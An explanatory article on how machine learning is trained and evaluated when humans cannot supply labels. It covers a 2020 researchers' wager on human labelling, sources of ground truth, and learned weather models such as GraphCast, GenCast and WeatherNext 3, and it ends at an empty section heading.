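# Machine learning on tasks people cannot do or label: weather forecasts, drug reactions and how the answers are checked

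## The claim that human labels become irrelevant

Machine learning is the practice of building computer programs that get better at a task by working through data, rather than by following rules somebody wrote out. Its most widely used form is supervised learning, which Ng (2018), in the engineering handbook *Machine Learning Yearning*, defines as learning a function from an input x to an output y, using labelled training examples (x, y). The label is y, the answer attached to an example. A person can label a photograph of a cat by typing "cat", but nobody knows what the air pressure over Iceland will be ten days from now, or which of several million reports about sick patients conceal an unknown side effect of a drug. Learned models still work on both problems, so something other than a person has to supply the answers used to train and score them.

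"Will Machine Learning Outgrow Human Labeling?" (Schaekermann, Homan and colleagues, 2020) appeared that December in *The AI Bookie*, *AI Magazine*'s column for wagers between researchers. Mike Schaekermann, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo, and Christopher Homan of the Rochester Institute of Technology bet that the field's reliance on human-labelled data would decrease within five years. Lora Aroyo and Praveen Paritosh, both at Google Research, bet against them.

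The wager began at a 2019 workshop. Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker (2021) recall in *Betting on bets* that they took over the room for an hour, handed out ideas for bets, split the participants into groups and had them draft arguments for each side. Some of the arguments are therefore probably more one-sided than their writers' own views.

### The two cases

Schaekermann and Homan expected sensors to take over much of the labelling, with wearable devices directly recording the heart or hormone problems that doctors now have to estimate. They also pointed out that doctors disagree when they read the same images, which makes their readings an unreliable standard for a scientific test. Researchers would therefore move to datasets that follow patients over years, and use each patient's later outcome as the label. They also argued that the "gearheads" who enjoy the mathematics of learning algorithms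 often dislike the messy work of collecting annotations and will use whatever data arrive automatically.

Their boldest argument was about tasks beyond human intelligence, which they guessed far outnumber the tasks people can already do. As examples, they said machine learning had helped find adverse drug reactions in more data than any human team could manage, and could forecast weather much faster and in finer detail than simulations (for which they cited a Google post on short-range rainfall). They wrote, "For most of these tasks human judgement will continue to be insufficient or irrelevant."

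Aroyo and Paritosh replied that passively collected data were already plentiful in many fields and had not removed the need for human labels. Search engines collect clicks and queries in bulk, yet demand for people's deliberate judgements kept growing, because somebody still has to work out what the clicks are useful for and what the user needed. They added that more and more systems must detect things that exist only in people's judgement, such as toxicity or fake news. If raters disagree about whether a post is toxic, the system should learn that disagreement too. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a later review of annotation research, calls a single "ground truth" for such data an illusion.

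Aroyo and Paritosh also argued that data nobody labelled on purpose, such as a company's old hiring records, carry the prejudices of whoever produced them, and that finding those prejudices takes fresh human labels. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) recounts one example. Amazon trained a hiring program on its managers' past decisions, with "hired" or "not hired" as the label. The program was never given applicants' gender, but Amazon found substantial gender bias in it and scrapped it. Lastly, Aroyo and Paritosh expected that users and regulators would want explanations from AI systems, and that building these would take still more human data. *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs* (Liu, 2023) makes a similar case for language models.

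The two sides are mostly discussing different kinds of task. Nearly every example against the proposition is a task about people: what they want, what offends them, whom they hire. The strongest examples for it concern the atmosphere and the body. Aroyo and Paritosh never claim that a person could label next week's weather. They answer that human intelligence is the more valuable kind to automate, and that nonhuman intelligences will have to deal with humans anyway. This may well be right, but the sentence about "insufficient or irrelevant" judgement is still supported by two examples and one citation.

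### How the bet was to be settled

The bettors agreed to draw a random sample of 60 papers every year from each of AAAI's own conference, the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NeurIPS) and The Web Conference. One bettor from each side would read each paper and decide whether it used human-labelled data to train or evaluate models. The two would discuss any disagreement, and if they could not resolve it, the column's "bookies" would settle it or exclude the paper. A one-sided two-proportion z-test at the 5% level would then compare the share of "yes" papers in 2025 with the share in 2020. Schaekermann and Homan would win if the share had fallen by a statistically significant amount, and Aroyo and Paritosh would win otherwise.

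The test statistic is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two years' shares, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of papers, and p the share in both years pooled. A one-sided test at 5% needs z above 1.645. Suppose that 108 of the 180 papers in 2020, or 60%, used human labels. If 92 papers did so in 2025, the pooled share is 200/360, z comes to 1.70 and the fall counts. With 93 papers z is 1.59 and it does not. So the share had to drop to about 51%, almost nine points in five years.

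This is a hard test for the side that predicted a decrease. If the true share fell from 60% to 55%, samples of this size would show a significant fall only about one time in four. Aroyo and Paritosh had predicted an increase, and under the rule they would win even if nothing changed.

The true starting share of papers that rely on human labels is unknown. Geiger and colleagues took a random sample of machine learning papers from 2013 to 2018, across many disciplines, and found that 103 of the 141 that built a classifier (73%) relied on human labels. Starting from 73%, the share would have had to fall to about 64%. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) surveyed 9,556 papers from recent AAAI and NeurIPS conferences and found that only 8.8% collected original data from human participants. The bet's question is much broader because it also covers papers that reuse other people's labels.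 Of the 103 papers Geiger and colleagues found, 58 used only such labels.

Because the wording is "training or evaluating", a model could learn entirely from sensors and still count as using human labels if a person graded its output. Language research has been shifting in roughly this direction. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers and found that after 2022 the growth was in people rating model output, while building datasets made up a shrinking share of the work. (The papers were picked by keywords about annotation, so the figures don't measure the share of all papers that use it.) *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) found that the proportion of dataset papers offering model-generated data rose between 2022 and 2024 at every conference it studied. Models can therefore take over much of the labelling without changing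 the number that the bettors chose.

Nobody seems to have settled the bet in public. The web edition showed no result in late August 2026, and neither did the column's listing a month earlier. If someone counts the papers, the wording and the test both favour Aroyo and Paritosh, but we would learn little about weather forecasts or drug reactions from their win.

### Where an answer can come from

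The bettors chose to count papers because they could not define a human label. Hypertension was the case that gave them trouble. Diagnosing cancer or depression usually takes a physician's judgement, but diagnosing hypertension takes hardly any once the blood pressure readings are available, and a drugstore kiosk can take those. Geiger and colleagues, who faced the same case, counted a label as human if it came from a doctor's diagnosis, but not if researchers had produced it by running a script that applied a threshold to recorded pressures. Even with such rules, it was hard to tell from a paper whether its labels were human. Before discussion, all the raters gave the same answer for only 37.5% of papers.

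It helps to ask the narrower question of what produced the answer. Researchers use the term "ground truth" for whatever record they treat as correct when they score a model. Despite the name, the record can contain errors, and the kind of errors depends on where it came from.

The most familiar source of labels is a person's judgement. For example, a radiologist marks a scan, or a paid worker on a website decides whether a review is positive. These labels are only as accurate as the person's judgement, and two people may label the same example differently.

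A measurement or a later outcome can replace a human label. A biopsy shows whether a lump was cancer, a gauge records the rain, and a patient recovers or does not. Much scientific data is already collected this way. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) looked at 4,041 papers describing scientific datasets and found that only 42% used an annotation process involving humans, while direct measurement and physical collection were among the most common ways of gathering data. But a label that requires no human judgement can still measure something other than what the researchers intended. Geiger and colleagues recount a study that claimed to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. The study took its labels from the source of each photograph, using mugshots for the criminals and professional profile pictures for everyone else. People tend to smile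 in profile pictures, and critics argued that the researchers had built a smile detector. More data from the same two sources would not have revealed the mistake.

In some fields, the answers used for training come from a simulation. Engineers write equations that describe a system, a computer solves them, and a model trains on the results. This can produce as many examples as the available computing power allows, including cases no instrument has recorded, but the model misses whatever the equations leave out.

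The last source is the automatic check, a program that accepts or rejects an answer without a person judging it. For example, a proof checker verifies a mathematical proof line by line, and a test suite runs software to see whether it works. Unlike all the other sources, an automatic check doesn't require anyone to know the answer beforehand, but someone has to write it, and it covers only what they thought to include.

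Aroyo and Paritosh are right that people are involved in every one of these cases, choosing the threshold for high blood pressure, the equations or the tests. But deciding once what counts as hypertension is a very different job from diagnosing a hundred thousand patients, and Schaekermann and Homan expected the second job to shrink.

### What "beyond human ability" can mean

The phrase that the bet leans on covers at least three situations, and the remedy differs in each.

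Sometimes a person could judge any single item, but there is too much data or too little time to judge them all. Researchers can still have people label any sample they choose and check the model against those labels.

In other tasks people can try, but no person reaches the accuracy wanted. Ng's examples are predicting film ratings, how long a delivery car will take, and whether to approve a loan. The car's arrival time can be recorded without relying on anyone's opinion, and then used to check whether the machine predicted it better than a person did. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) considers tasks without such a record, such as judging the sentiment of a text, where the usual ground truth is the pooled opinion of human annotators. If a model is right and the annotators are wrong, the model is marked wrong. The paper therefore estimates how accurate the annotators are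 and puts a bound on the probability that a model beats the average annotator. On that basis it reports that some existing models had already done so.

The hardest case is an answer that no person can verify even after seeing it. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) start from the premise that humans would be "poor proxies for ground truth" for a superhuman model. They therefore look for answers that cannot all be right, rather than checking whether each one is correct. They found a chess engine that gave opposing valuations to equivalent positions, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after they added a felony to his record. Such a contradiction proves that something is wrong, but finding none is only weak evidence that a model is right, because its mistakes can be consistent.

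Weather forecasting is one of the tasks that people cannot do accurately enough. A forecaster can guess the weather ten days ahead, but nobody needs the guess as a label because instruments will record the actual weather. Instruments do not cover the whole globe, so the record that weather models learn from combines measurements with simulation. Human judgement does seem irrelevant to labelling the weather, but this was already so before machine learning; the rival to machine learning in Schaekermann and Homan's weather example was a computer simulation.

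Drug reactions differ from weather forecasts, though the bet treats them alike, because checking the answers still takes human judgement. A pharmacist can read one report of a suspected reaction and form a view of it, but no team can read millions. A program might read them and pick out a drug and a reaction that appear together suspiciously often. No instrument shows whether the drug caused the illness, and waiting does not settle the question as it does for a forecast. Someone has to weigh the cases or run a study.

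### What a human baseline provides

Engineers lose something when people cannot do a task, even where a better source of labels exists. Ng lists three benefits of human ability. People can supply accurate labels. They can also look at a mistake and see what went wrong. For example, if a speech recogniser writes "a pear of apples", any listener knows that the word was "pair" and can explain which clue shows this. Finally, human performance gives an estimate of the lowest achievable error, which affects nearly every later decision.

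Ng's example is a speech recogniser that gets 15% of its training clips wrong and 30% of new clips. Suppose 14% of the clips are so noisy that no human can make them out. He then splits the error on new clips into three parts:

30% = 14% (unavoidable) + 1% (avoidable bias) + 15% (variance)

Avoidable bias is the gap between the training error and the best achievable error. Variance is the additional error on clips the program was not trained on. With these numbers, the training error can hardly be reduced, so the engineer should gather more data, the standard remedy for variance. If people could understand every clip, the best achievable error would be close to zero and the avoidable bias would be 15%, so the engineer should also use a bigger model. The program and its scores are the same in both cases, but the advice differs because it depends on what people are known to be able to do.

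Which person's error rate to use depends on the purpose. In another of Ng's examples, an untrained person misreads 15% of X-rays, a junior doctor 10%, an experienced doctor 5%, and a team of doctors discussing each image together misreads 2%. Ng uses the team's 2% to estimate the best achievable error, because that error cannot be higher than a rate people have already achieved.

The argument works only when the labels are more accurate than the doctors, for instance when they come from a biopsy. Ng's later letter, *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2*, describes people who inspect phones for scratches by looking at the same pictures as the algorithm. If a second inspector disagrees with the first on one phone in ten, "human-level performance" is 90%, but this only measures how often two people agree, so beating it would mean very little. Ng would prefer that the inspectors agree on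 a rule, such as counting scratches of 1.5 millimetres or more, and label the phones again. A human baseline is therefore most useful when the answers come from something other than human opinion and people can still do the task well.

When people cannot do the task, all three aids weaken. Nobody can label the ideal next book for each of a shop's customers, although the shop can show people books and see what they buy. Hardly anyone can predict the stock market, so when a program does no better than chance, intuition helps little in fixing it. If a recommender already works quite well, its builders cannot tell how much better it could get. Ng observes that progress is usually slower once machines outperform people, but that these aids still work on any subset of examples where people do better, such as very rapid speech.

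Weather forecasting is better off than the stock market in this respect. Developers can use the observed weather as labels, and they can compare a learned model with physics-based forecasts to see where the older method does better. They still cannot learn from the labels or the comparison how small the error in a ten-day forecast could ever become.

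## How a weather model learns from recorded weather

A learned weather model is a neural network that takes in the state of the atmosphere at one time and predicts its state a few hours later. It trains on past weather, with the later state as the label. But nobody has measured a complete state of the atmosphere. Weather stations are dense in Europe and North America and rare in the Himalayas, and satellites measure radiation, from which people infer temperature and moisture. The complete states used for training come from older, physics-based forecasting, so that method shapes what the newer models learn.

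### From observations to an analysis

A physics-based forecast, also known as numerical weather prediction, begins with readings from stations, ships, balloons, aircraft and satellites. Data assimilation turns these readings into an analysis, which is an estimate of the whole atmosphere on a regular grid. A supercomputer starts from the analysis and solves the equations of atmospheric motion in short time steps until it reaches the day being forecast.

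There are far too few readings to fill the grid, so assimilation starts from a short forecast made a few hours earlier. This forecast, known as the background, has a value for every quantity at every point. The assimilation program moves those values towards the new readings, and how far it moves them depends on which of the two is likely to be more accurate. For a single temperature the rule is

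analysis = background + K × (reading − background), where K = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_r²)

and σ_b and σ_r are the typical errors of the background and the reading. Suppose the background is 10°C, give or take 2, and a thermometer shows 13°C, give or take 1. Then K is 4/5 and the analysis is 12.4°C. Real systems do this for millions of values together, so one reading also corrects its surroundings. Where there are no readings nearby, the analysis is more or less the short forecast. The computer runs the physics-based model forward from the new analysis to get the next background, and the cycle starts again.

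A reanalysis applies the same procedure to old observations, using one version of the model throughout. The main one is ERA5, produced by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It gives the weather for every hour over many decades, on a grid with points about 28 kilometres apart at the equator. According to *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), ECMWF made it with the physics-based model it ran for most of 2016. The assimilation method, 4D-Var, takes twelve hours of observations at a time and looks for the starting state of the atmosphere that makes the model's run best fit both those observations and the previous forecast. ERA5's temperature for a remote stretch of ocean in 1985 is therefore largely the output of a 2016 model, adjusted to fit any nearby observations.

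Lam and colleagues could not fairly use ERA5 as the ground truth for scoring ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. Those forecasts start from a different analysis, so they would have shown an error even at the starting time. The researchers instead scored them against the starting states of ECMWF's later forecasts. They also left rainfall out of the comparison because ERA5's rainfall data has known biases.

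The start time of a forecast can also make a test unfair. The ERA5 state for midnight uses observations made up to nine hours later, so a model that starts from it has information no forecaster could have had at the time. Lam and colleagues started their test forecasts at 6:00 and 18:00, when ERA5 uses observations made no more than three hours later, the same as ECMWF's operational system.

ERA5 depends on equations that people wrote and on how much they decided to trust each kind of instrument. A network trained on ERA5 can inherit any systematic errors that result.

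### The training loop

Most learned weather models use the method summarised in *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (Adamov, Fuhrer and colleagues, 2026). A model is trained on more than forty years of ERA5 to predict the global atmosphere six hours ahead, and its output is then fed back in repeatedly to produce a forecast of many days. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2022, is a good example because its builders documented nearly every choice they made.

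GraphCast represents the state of the weather as about 236 million numbers. Each of its 1,038,240 grid points has 227 of them, covering six quantities, such as temperature, humidity and wind, at 37 heights in the atmosphere, and five more quantities at the surface. One state every six hours from 1979 to 2017 gives roughly 57,000 states, and each serves as a label for predictions from earlier states and as an input for predicting later ones.

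In each round of training, GraphCast receives the current weather state and the one from six hours earlier. The earlier state helps fill in information about the coming weather that the current one lacks. Adding a third state did not help enough to justify the extra memory. The network predicts the change over the next six hours, which is added to the current state to give the forecast. The training program then compares the forecast with ERA5's state for that time and slightly adjusts the network's 36.7 million parameters to reduce the error.

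The error is a weighted average of squared differences:

error = average of a_i × s_j × w_j × (forecast − ERA5)²

Here i is the grid point and j the quantity and height. The factor a_i is the area of the grid cell, which shrinks towards the poles. The factor s_j corrects for how much each quantity naturally changes in six hours. The researchers labelled no weather, but they chose the last factor, w_j, which sets how much each quantity counts. They gave the temperature two metres above the ground a weight of 1, and surface wind, pressure and rainfall a weight of 0.1 each. In the upper air they weighted each level by its pressure, so everything from roughly 20 kilometres up received only 0.66% of the total. GraphCast later did worst against the physics-based model in the stratosphere, where these low weights apply.

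A network trained only on ERA5 states as input will have trouble with its own slightly wrong forecasts. Later in training, the program therefore ran GraphCast for several steps in a row, feeding each forecast back in and scoring every step, and gradually increased the number of steps from one to twelve, or three days. In use, GraphCast repeats the six-hour step 40 times to reach ten days. Newer models go to fifteen days, in either 60 steps of six hours or 30 steps of twelve. The later part of such a forecast is much further ahead than the training error measured directly, so it relies on the short steps being good enough to chain together.

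### Inside GraphCast

A grid of latitude and longitude suits a neural network poorly because its points crowd together near the poles, so GraphCast does most of its computation on a more even mesh. The designers started with an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. They split each triangle into four smaller ones and moved the new corners out onto the sphere. Doing this six times gave them 40,962 points, about 110 kilometres apart.

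They also kept the links from every earlier stage. The original icosahedron's links are about 7,000 kilometres long, and each stage halves the length. The result, which they call a multi-mesh, has short links between neighbours and long ones across oceans. It has 327,660 links, counting each direction separately.

The first part of the network, the encoder, moves the weather from the grid to the mesh. Each grid point has 474 inputs. Of these, 454 are the 227 weather values at two times, and 15 are values that can be calculated in advance, such as the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere. The other five are fixed facts about the place, including the height of the ground and whether it is land or sea. A small neural network turns these inputs into a list of 512 numbers, and a second network passes the information along links to nearby mesh points.

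The second part, the processor, runs 16 rounds of "message passing" on the mesh. Each link and each point carries its own list of 512 numbers. In every round the network computes

message = f(link, sending point, receiving point)

update = g(receiving point, sum of all messages arriving there)

and adds the results to what the links and points already held. The functions f and g are small neural networks. Each round has its own pair, but within a round the same pair applies everywhere on Earth, so whatever GraphCast learns from storms over the Atlantic also applies over the Pacific. Sixteen rounds along only the shortest links would carry information less than 2,000 kilometres. With the long links it can cross the globe in a few rounds.

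Finally, the decoder transfers information from the mesh back to the grid. Each grid point receives information from the three corners of the mesh triangle that contains it, and another small network converts this into the 227 predicted changes. GraphCast does not solve any equations of motion, so it has to learn any regularity in how air moves from the ERA5 examples.

### Why squared error blurs a forecast

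Suppose that a gust tomorrow will be either 10 or 30 metres per second, with equal chance. If a model has to give one number, f, its expected squared error is

½(f − 10)² + ½(f − 30)² = (f − 20)² + 100

The expected squared error is lowest at f = 20, where it equals 100. A forecast of either 10 or 30 has an expected squared error of 200. Training on squared error therefore pushes the model towards forecasting 20, even though the actual gust will be 10 or 30.

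On a map, the same effect blurs anything whose position is uncertain. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasts of Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019. GraphCast's forecast was already blurry one day ahead and blurrier still at fifteen days. It looked much like the average of 50 separate sharp forecasts from the paper's own model.

Averaging also distorts quantities calculated from the forecast. Wind speed is √(u² + v²), where u is the eastward part of the wind and v the northward part. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 20 metres per second from the east or from the west, the average of u is zero, and the calculated speed is zero as well. Price and colleagues found that wind speeds derived from GraphCast's forecasts were much too low on average.

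Physics-based models do not blur in this way, because each run follows the equations to one definite outcome. Blurring lowers squared error, but it explains little of GraphCast's advantage on that measure. Lam and colleagues tested this by blurring the physics-based forecasts too, by whatever amount gave them the lowest error. GraphCast was still better on 88% of the combinations of quantity, height and lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made), down from 90% before the blurring.

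The average is also what some users want, such as those who need the expected temperature for next week. It is much less useful to someone deciding whether a crane can withstand the wind. ECMWF still runs a learned model trained on squared error. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that the model went into daily operation on 25 February 2025.

### Training on the whole range of outcomes

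Forecasters account for uncertainty by running an ensemble, which is many forecasts from one starting time. If the forecasts differ widely, the weather is hard to predict. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble has 50 members, each with a slightly different starting state and random changes to the simulated physics during the run.

Varying the starting state is much less effective with a network like GraphCast. When Price and colleagues tried it, the ensemble was consistently overconfident even after they added random disturbances. Adamov and colleagues instead made small random changes to the parameters of four finished models. For forecasts ten days ahead, the ensembles scored 0.04 to 0.13 below the best ensemble model trained for the purpose, on a scale where 0 is no better than knowing the usual weather for the season and 1 is perfect. These are quite good scores for no extra training, but the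 best place to make the changes was different in every model. A more general solution is to train the network on a score for the whole ensemble.

The usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the outcome is z or less, and let y be what happened. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

where 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. For an ensemble, the same score is the average distance between the members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between two members picked at random:

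CRPS = average |x − y| − ½ × average |x − x′|

In the gust example, if half of a large ensemble predicts 10 and the other half 30, the members are on average 10 away from whichever outcome occurs. Two members picked at random are also 10 apart on average, and half of that is subtracted, so the score is 10 − 5 = 5. If every member predicts 20, they are still 10 away from the outcome, but there is no spread to subtract, so the score is 10. An ensemble that predicts only 10 also scores 10 on average. The model therefore gets its best CRPS, which is the lowest, by producing both real possibilities in the right proportion.

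Alet, Price and colleagues (2025), in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, trained a model directly on this score. They call their design a Functional Generative Network. During training it makes only two forecasts at a time, x₁ and x₂, and the score is

½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

If each forecast is 10 or 30 at random, this comes to 5 on average, so two forecasts are enough to estimate a large ensemble's score.

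The two forecasts differ because the network draws 32 new random numbers for each ensemble member at each six-hour step. These numbers feed into every layer of the network and alter its calculations in the same way all over the globe. Alet and colleagues also trained four separate networks and divided the ensemble among them, to represent uncertainty about the model itself.

The score is calculated separately for each place, so it does not measure whether the forecasts for different places fit together. Suppose two neighbouring towns will either both have a storm or both stay calm. An ensemble in which half the members have a storm in each town gets the same score whether or not the storms occur in the same members. The model still produced realistic weather systems, and it did better than GenCast on regional averages and maximums, which it had not trained on. Alet and colleagues speculate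 that this is because about 87 million output values depend on only 32 random numbers. The network cannot vary the weather in each town independently, so the easiest way to get every place right may be to learn how places vary together, though the design does not guarantee that it will.

Some of the model's forecasts contain faint honeycomb patterns that match the mesh inside the network. One of the separately trained networks also produced unstable forecasts. The team noticed this when they examined how the variation in its forecasts was split between large and small scales, and they trained a replacement. People still had to recognise errors in the output, even though the labels needed no human judgement.

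GenCast, the model Price and colleagues built, produces sharp forecasts in a different way. It is a diffusion model, like many image generators. During training, the program adds random noise to the true next state, and the network learns to remove it, given the two previous states. To make a forecast, GenCast starts from pure noise and refines it in many small steps until it has a plausible state for twelve hours later. Early on, when the state is almost all noise, its estimate for the gust would be near 20. As the noise shrinks, the estimate settles near either 10 or 30 depending on the starting noise, so different starting noise gives different ensemble members. GenCast learned only single twelve-hour steps, but its forecasts stay coherent when it takes 30 of them in a row. The drawback is that each twelve-hour step needs many passes through the network, while a Functional Generative Network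 needs one.

These networks are trained without labels for where uncertainty should grow. In *Sonny-ENS*, Cheon (2026) examined where it grows in a smaller model trained on CRPS. Within each of the model's networks, the only randomness is dropout, which switches off random internal connections at each step. Dropout caused the most initial variation in the tropics, but over the next three days the ensemble's spread grew most in the middle latitudes, where small disturbances grow into storms. The map of this growth had a correlation of 0.91 with a standard measure of atmospheric instability.

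This suggests that the network learned something real about how weather errors grow. But both maps have high values in the middle latitudes and low values at the equator, so even a rough resemblance would give a high correlation. Adamov and colleagues note that researchers still dispute whether learned models capture the dynamics of the atmosphere or only statistical patterns in the record.

### Learning from raw observations

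A model that learns only from analyses can at best reproduce them, errors included. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) lists further drawbacks. ECMWF produces a global analysis only every six hours and needs about three more to finish and publish it, so the latest one is always between six and twelve hours out of date. Assimilation also uses images from geostationary satellites only indirectly and loses some of their information.

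WeatherNext 3, Google's newest weather model, takes in satellite images directly. New images arrive every hour, about an hour after they are taken, so the model can issue a new forecast each hour. But it still starts from an analysis or, sometimes, from a short physics-based forecast made from one. At 14:00, for instance, the latest images are from 13:00 but the latest analysis is from 6:00. WeatherNext 3 then starts from ECMWF's two-hour physics-based forecast for 8:00 and adds the images from 8:00 to 13:00.

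Its labels have also changed. Besides analyses, they now include satellite images, rainfall estimates, weather station and ship readings, and the recorded positions and strengths of tropical cyclones, which human analysts determine after each storm. The model uses the Functional Generative Network design and learns to reduce CRPS on each type of label.

Station readings are difficult to use because most of the globe has no stations. WeatherNext 3 has a separate output for them, which predicts the temperature and moisture at any point from the network's internal description of the weather there, the height of the ground, and whether the point is on land or sea. Rasp and colleagues kept 5% of the land stations out of training, and at those stations this output's errors were well below those of forecasts made from analyses alone. However, they held the rest of the network fixed while training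 this output, so WeatherNext 3 learned from the stations how to convert its forecast into local temperature, but the underlying forecast did not change.

Some of the labels also came from an analysis. At first the station output was badly biased in places with few instruments, such as the Andes, the Himalayas and some high-latitude seas. To correct this, Rasp and colleagues added 2,000 "pseudo-stations" at random locations every hour, with readings taken from ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analysis. They report that this greatly reduced the biases and did not make the output worse at the stations they had held back. But in a region with hardly any thermometers, there is presumably little except an analysis to measure the bias against.

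They also used ERA5 to clean the real readings. If a temperature differed from ERA5 by more than 5°C, they dropped it from training. Many such readings must come from broken instruments, but a correct reading from a cold mountain valley that a 28-kilometre grid cannot represent might differ by just as much. They did not apply this filter to the test data, so the scores at held-back stations do not depend on it.

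The rainfall results show most clearly how much a model's forecasts depend on its labels. WeatherNext 3 makes three rainfall forecasts, each trained on different data. One learned from the analysis's own rainfall, and another from IMERG, a NASA product that combines satellite measurements and adjusts them to rain gauges. The third learned from PARDIG, an experimental estimate produced by a model trained to predict readings from a radar in space. The IMERG-trained forecast scores better than the PARDIG-trained one against IMERG, but worse against ground radar in the United States, and the two are about equal against gauges over a full day. Both come from the same network and describe the same rain, so each seems to have learned the peculiarities of its own record along with the weather, which a test against only one record would have hidden. Rasp and colleagues scored both against several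 records because no single one is reliable enough.

### Assimilation without a physics-based model

WeatherNext 3 relies on ECMWF for assimilation. *Bridging Artificial Intelligence and Data Assimilation* (Takeshima, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2025) tests a system, ClimaX-LETKF, that runs the usual assimilation cycle but makes the short forecast with a neural network, ClimaX, instead of a physics-based model. Every six hours, the system corrects 20 of these forecasts with real readings from surface stations, ships, balloons, aircraft and satellites. The correction method, which several national weather services use, estimates the background's error from how much the 20 forecasts differ. This estimate takes the place of σ_b in the rule above.

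The system ran through two years of observations, 2016 and 2017, without physics-based forecasts to keep it from drifting. This was hard because small errors can build up from one cycle to the next. The run tested whether the cycle would remain stable. With grid points more than 600 kilometres apart at the equator, the system was too coarse to compete with an operational one.

After each correction the 20 states agree too closely, and the system's stability depended on how it spread them out again. It can stretch the differences that remain after the correction or mix back in some of the differences from before. Physics-based systems are usually more stable with stretching, but with ClimaX, stretching led to sudden jumps in error, and by the spring of 2017 the forecasts were getting worse at every setting. Mixing worked throughout, and worked best when 90% of the differences came from before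 the correction, compared with 76% to 80% in earlier physics-based systems.

Takeshima and colleagues suggest this happens because a correction can leave the wind and pressure at some point slightly out of balance. A physics-based model tends to restore the balance as it runs, because its equations link the two. ClimaX was trained on ERA5 states, which are already balanced, and seems to be much worse at recovering from unbalanced ones. If this is right, it is a drawback of training on balanced labels, and tests that start from ERA5 would not reveal it. The researchers tested only one rather simple network, so stronger models may do better.

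ClimaX-LETKF also depends on the physics-based model, which supplied the labels even though it no longer takes part in the daily cycle. ClimaX trained on ten years of a reduced version of ERA5, with squared error as its score. The 20 starting states and the ground truth for the final scores came from the same dataset.

A few research groups want to remove it there as well. Rasp and colleagues cite a 2026 system, AIFS-DOP, that predicts future observations directly from past ones, so its labels are instrument readings. They add that most global models working directly from observations are either not yet in daily use or have coarser grids than physics-based models. Such models also have no surface temperature labels for places without thermometers, which is where WeatherNext 3 needed its pseudo-stations.

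## Accuracy, speed and resolution in tests on past weather

A model can reproduce the weather it trained on well and still forecast poorly, so researchers test it on a period after its training data ends. They run the model from starting states in that period, compare its forecasts with the record of what happened, and score a physics-based model on the same period. GraphCast, for instance, trained on data from 1979 to 2017 and was tested mainly on 2018.

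Days picked at random from the whole record would make a much easier test, because the weather changes little from one day to the next. If a model had trained on Monday and Wednesday, its training data would already include weather similar to Tuesday's. Developers also need a separate year for choosing between designs, since the version they pick will tend to score slightly too well on the data used to pick it. For WeatherNext 3, Rasp and colleagues chose between designs using a version trained on data to the end of 2022. They then extended the training data to the end of 2023 and tested on 2024.

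### The rainfall model behind the 2020 claim

In the wager by Schaekermann, Homan and colleagues, the side that expected human labels to decline wrote that machine learning could forecast weather "orders of magnitude faster, at greater spatial resolution and with significantly less input data" than simulations. The only source they cite for this, in a footnote, is *Using Machine Learning to “Nowcast” Precipitation in High Resolution* (Hickey, 2020), a post on Google's research blog about forecasting rain up to six hours ahead over the continental United States.

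*Machine Learning for Precipitation Nowcasting from Radar Images* (Agrawal, Barrington and colleagues, 2019), a short paper by the same team, describes a network with no physics built in. It uses rainfall maps from the past hour to estimate whether the rain in each square kilometre will exceed 0.1, 1 and 2.5 millimetres per hour one hour later. The label is the map recorded at that later time. Agrawal and colleagues trained the network on data from 2018 and tested it on data from half of 2017 and half of 2019.

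They compared it with three other methods. One assumes the rain will stay exactly as it is, and another tracks the rain's movement and assumes it will continue. The third is the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR), a physics-based model with a 3-kilometre grid from NOAA, the US weather agency. One hour ahead, the network did better than all three on precision (the share of places with forecast rain that got it) and recall (the share of rainy places that the forecast included). For forecasts about five or more hours ahead, HRRR was consistently better. Hickey attributes this partly to HRRR's three-dimensional physics, because it is hard to see clouds forming in two-dimensional images.

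The test favoured the network because the ground truth was the same kind of map it had trained on. HRRR's forecast was also for the total rain over an hour, while the network and the maps gave the rate at one moment. Agrawal and colleagues used the total because, of HRRR's rainfall forecasts, it matched the maps best. But the test also favoured HRRR by including its one-hour forecast, which takes more than an hour to compute and so arrives too late to use. Someone who wanted to know about the next hour would have had to use a three-hour forecast made two hours earlier.

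The 2020 sentence can be checked against the reported speed, resolution and input. The network's forecast was ready within 5 to 10 minutes, including the time to collect the data, while HRRR needed one to three hours of computing. The network was therefore 6 to 36 times faster, or roughly one order of magnitude. The computing alone may well have been thousands of times faster, but Hickey calls it only "nearly instantaneous" and gives no figure. The network's grid was three times finer in each direction. Its input was much smaller, although the rainfall maps it used already combined radar with surface readings and some numerical weather prediction.

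So the post supports the claim only for rain, in one country, over the next few hours. Two years later, Lam and colleagues still described physics-based systems as the most accurate for forecasts up to ten days ahead, and presented GraphCast as the model that surpassed them.

### What the headline percentages count

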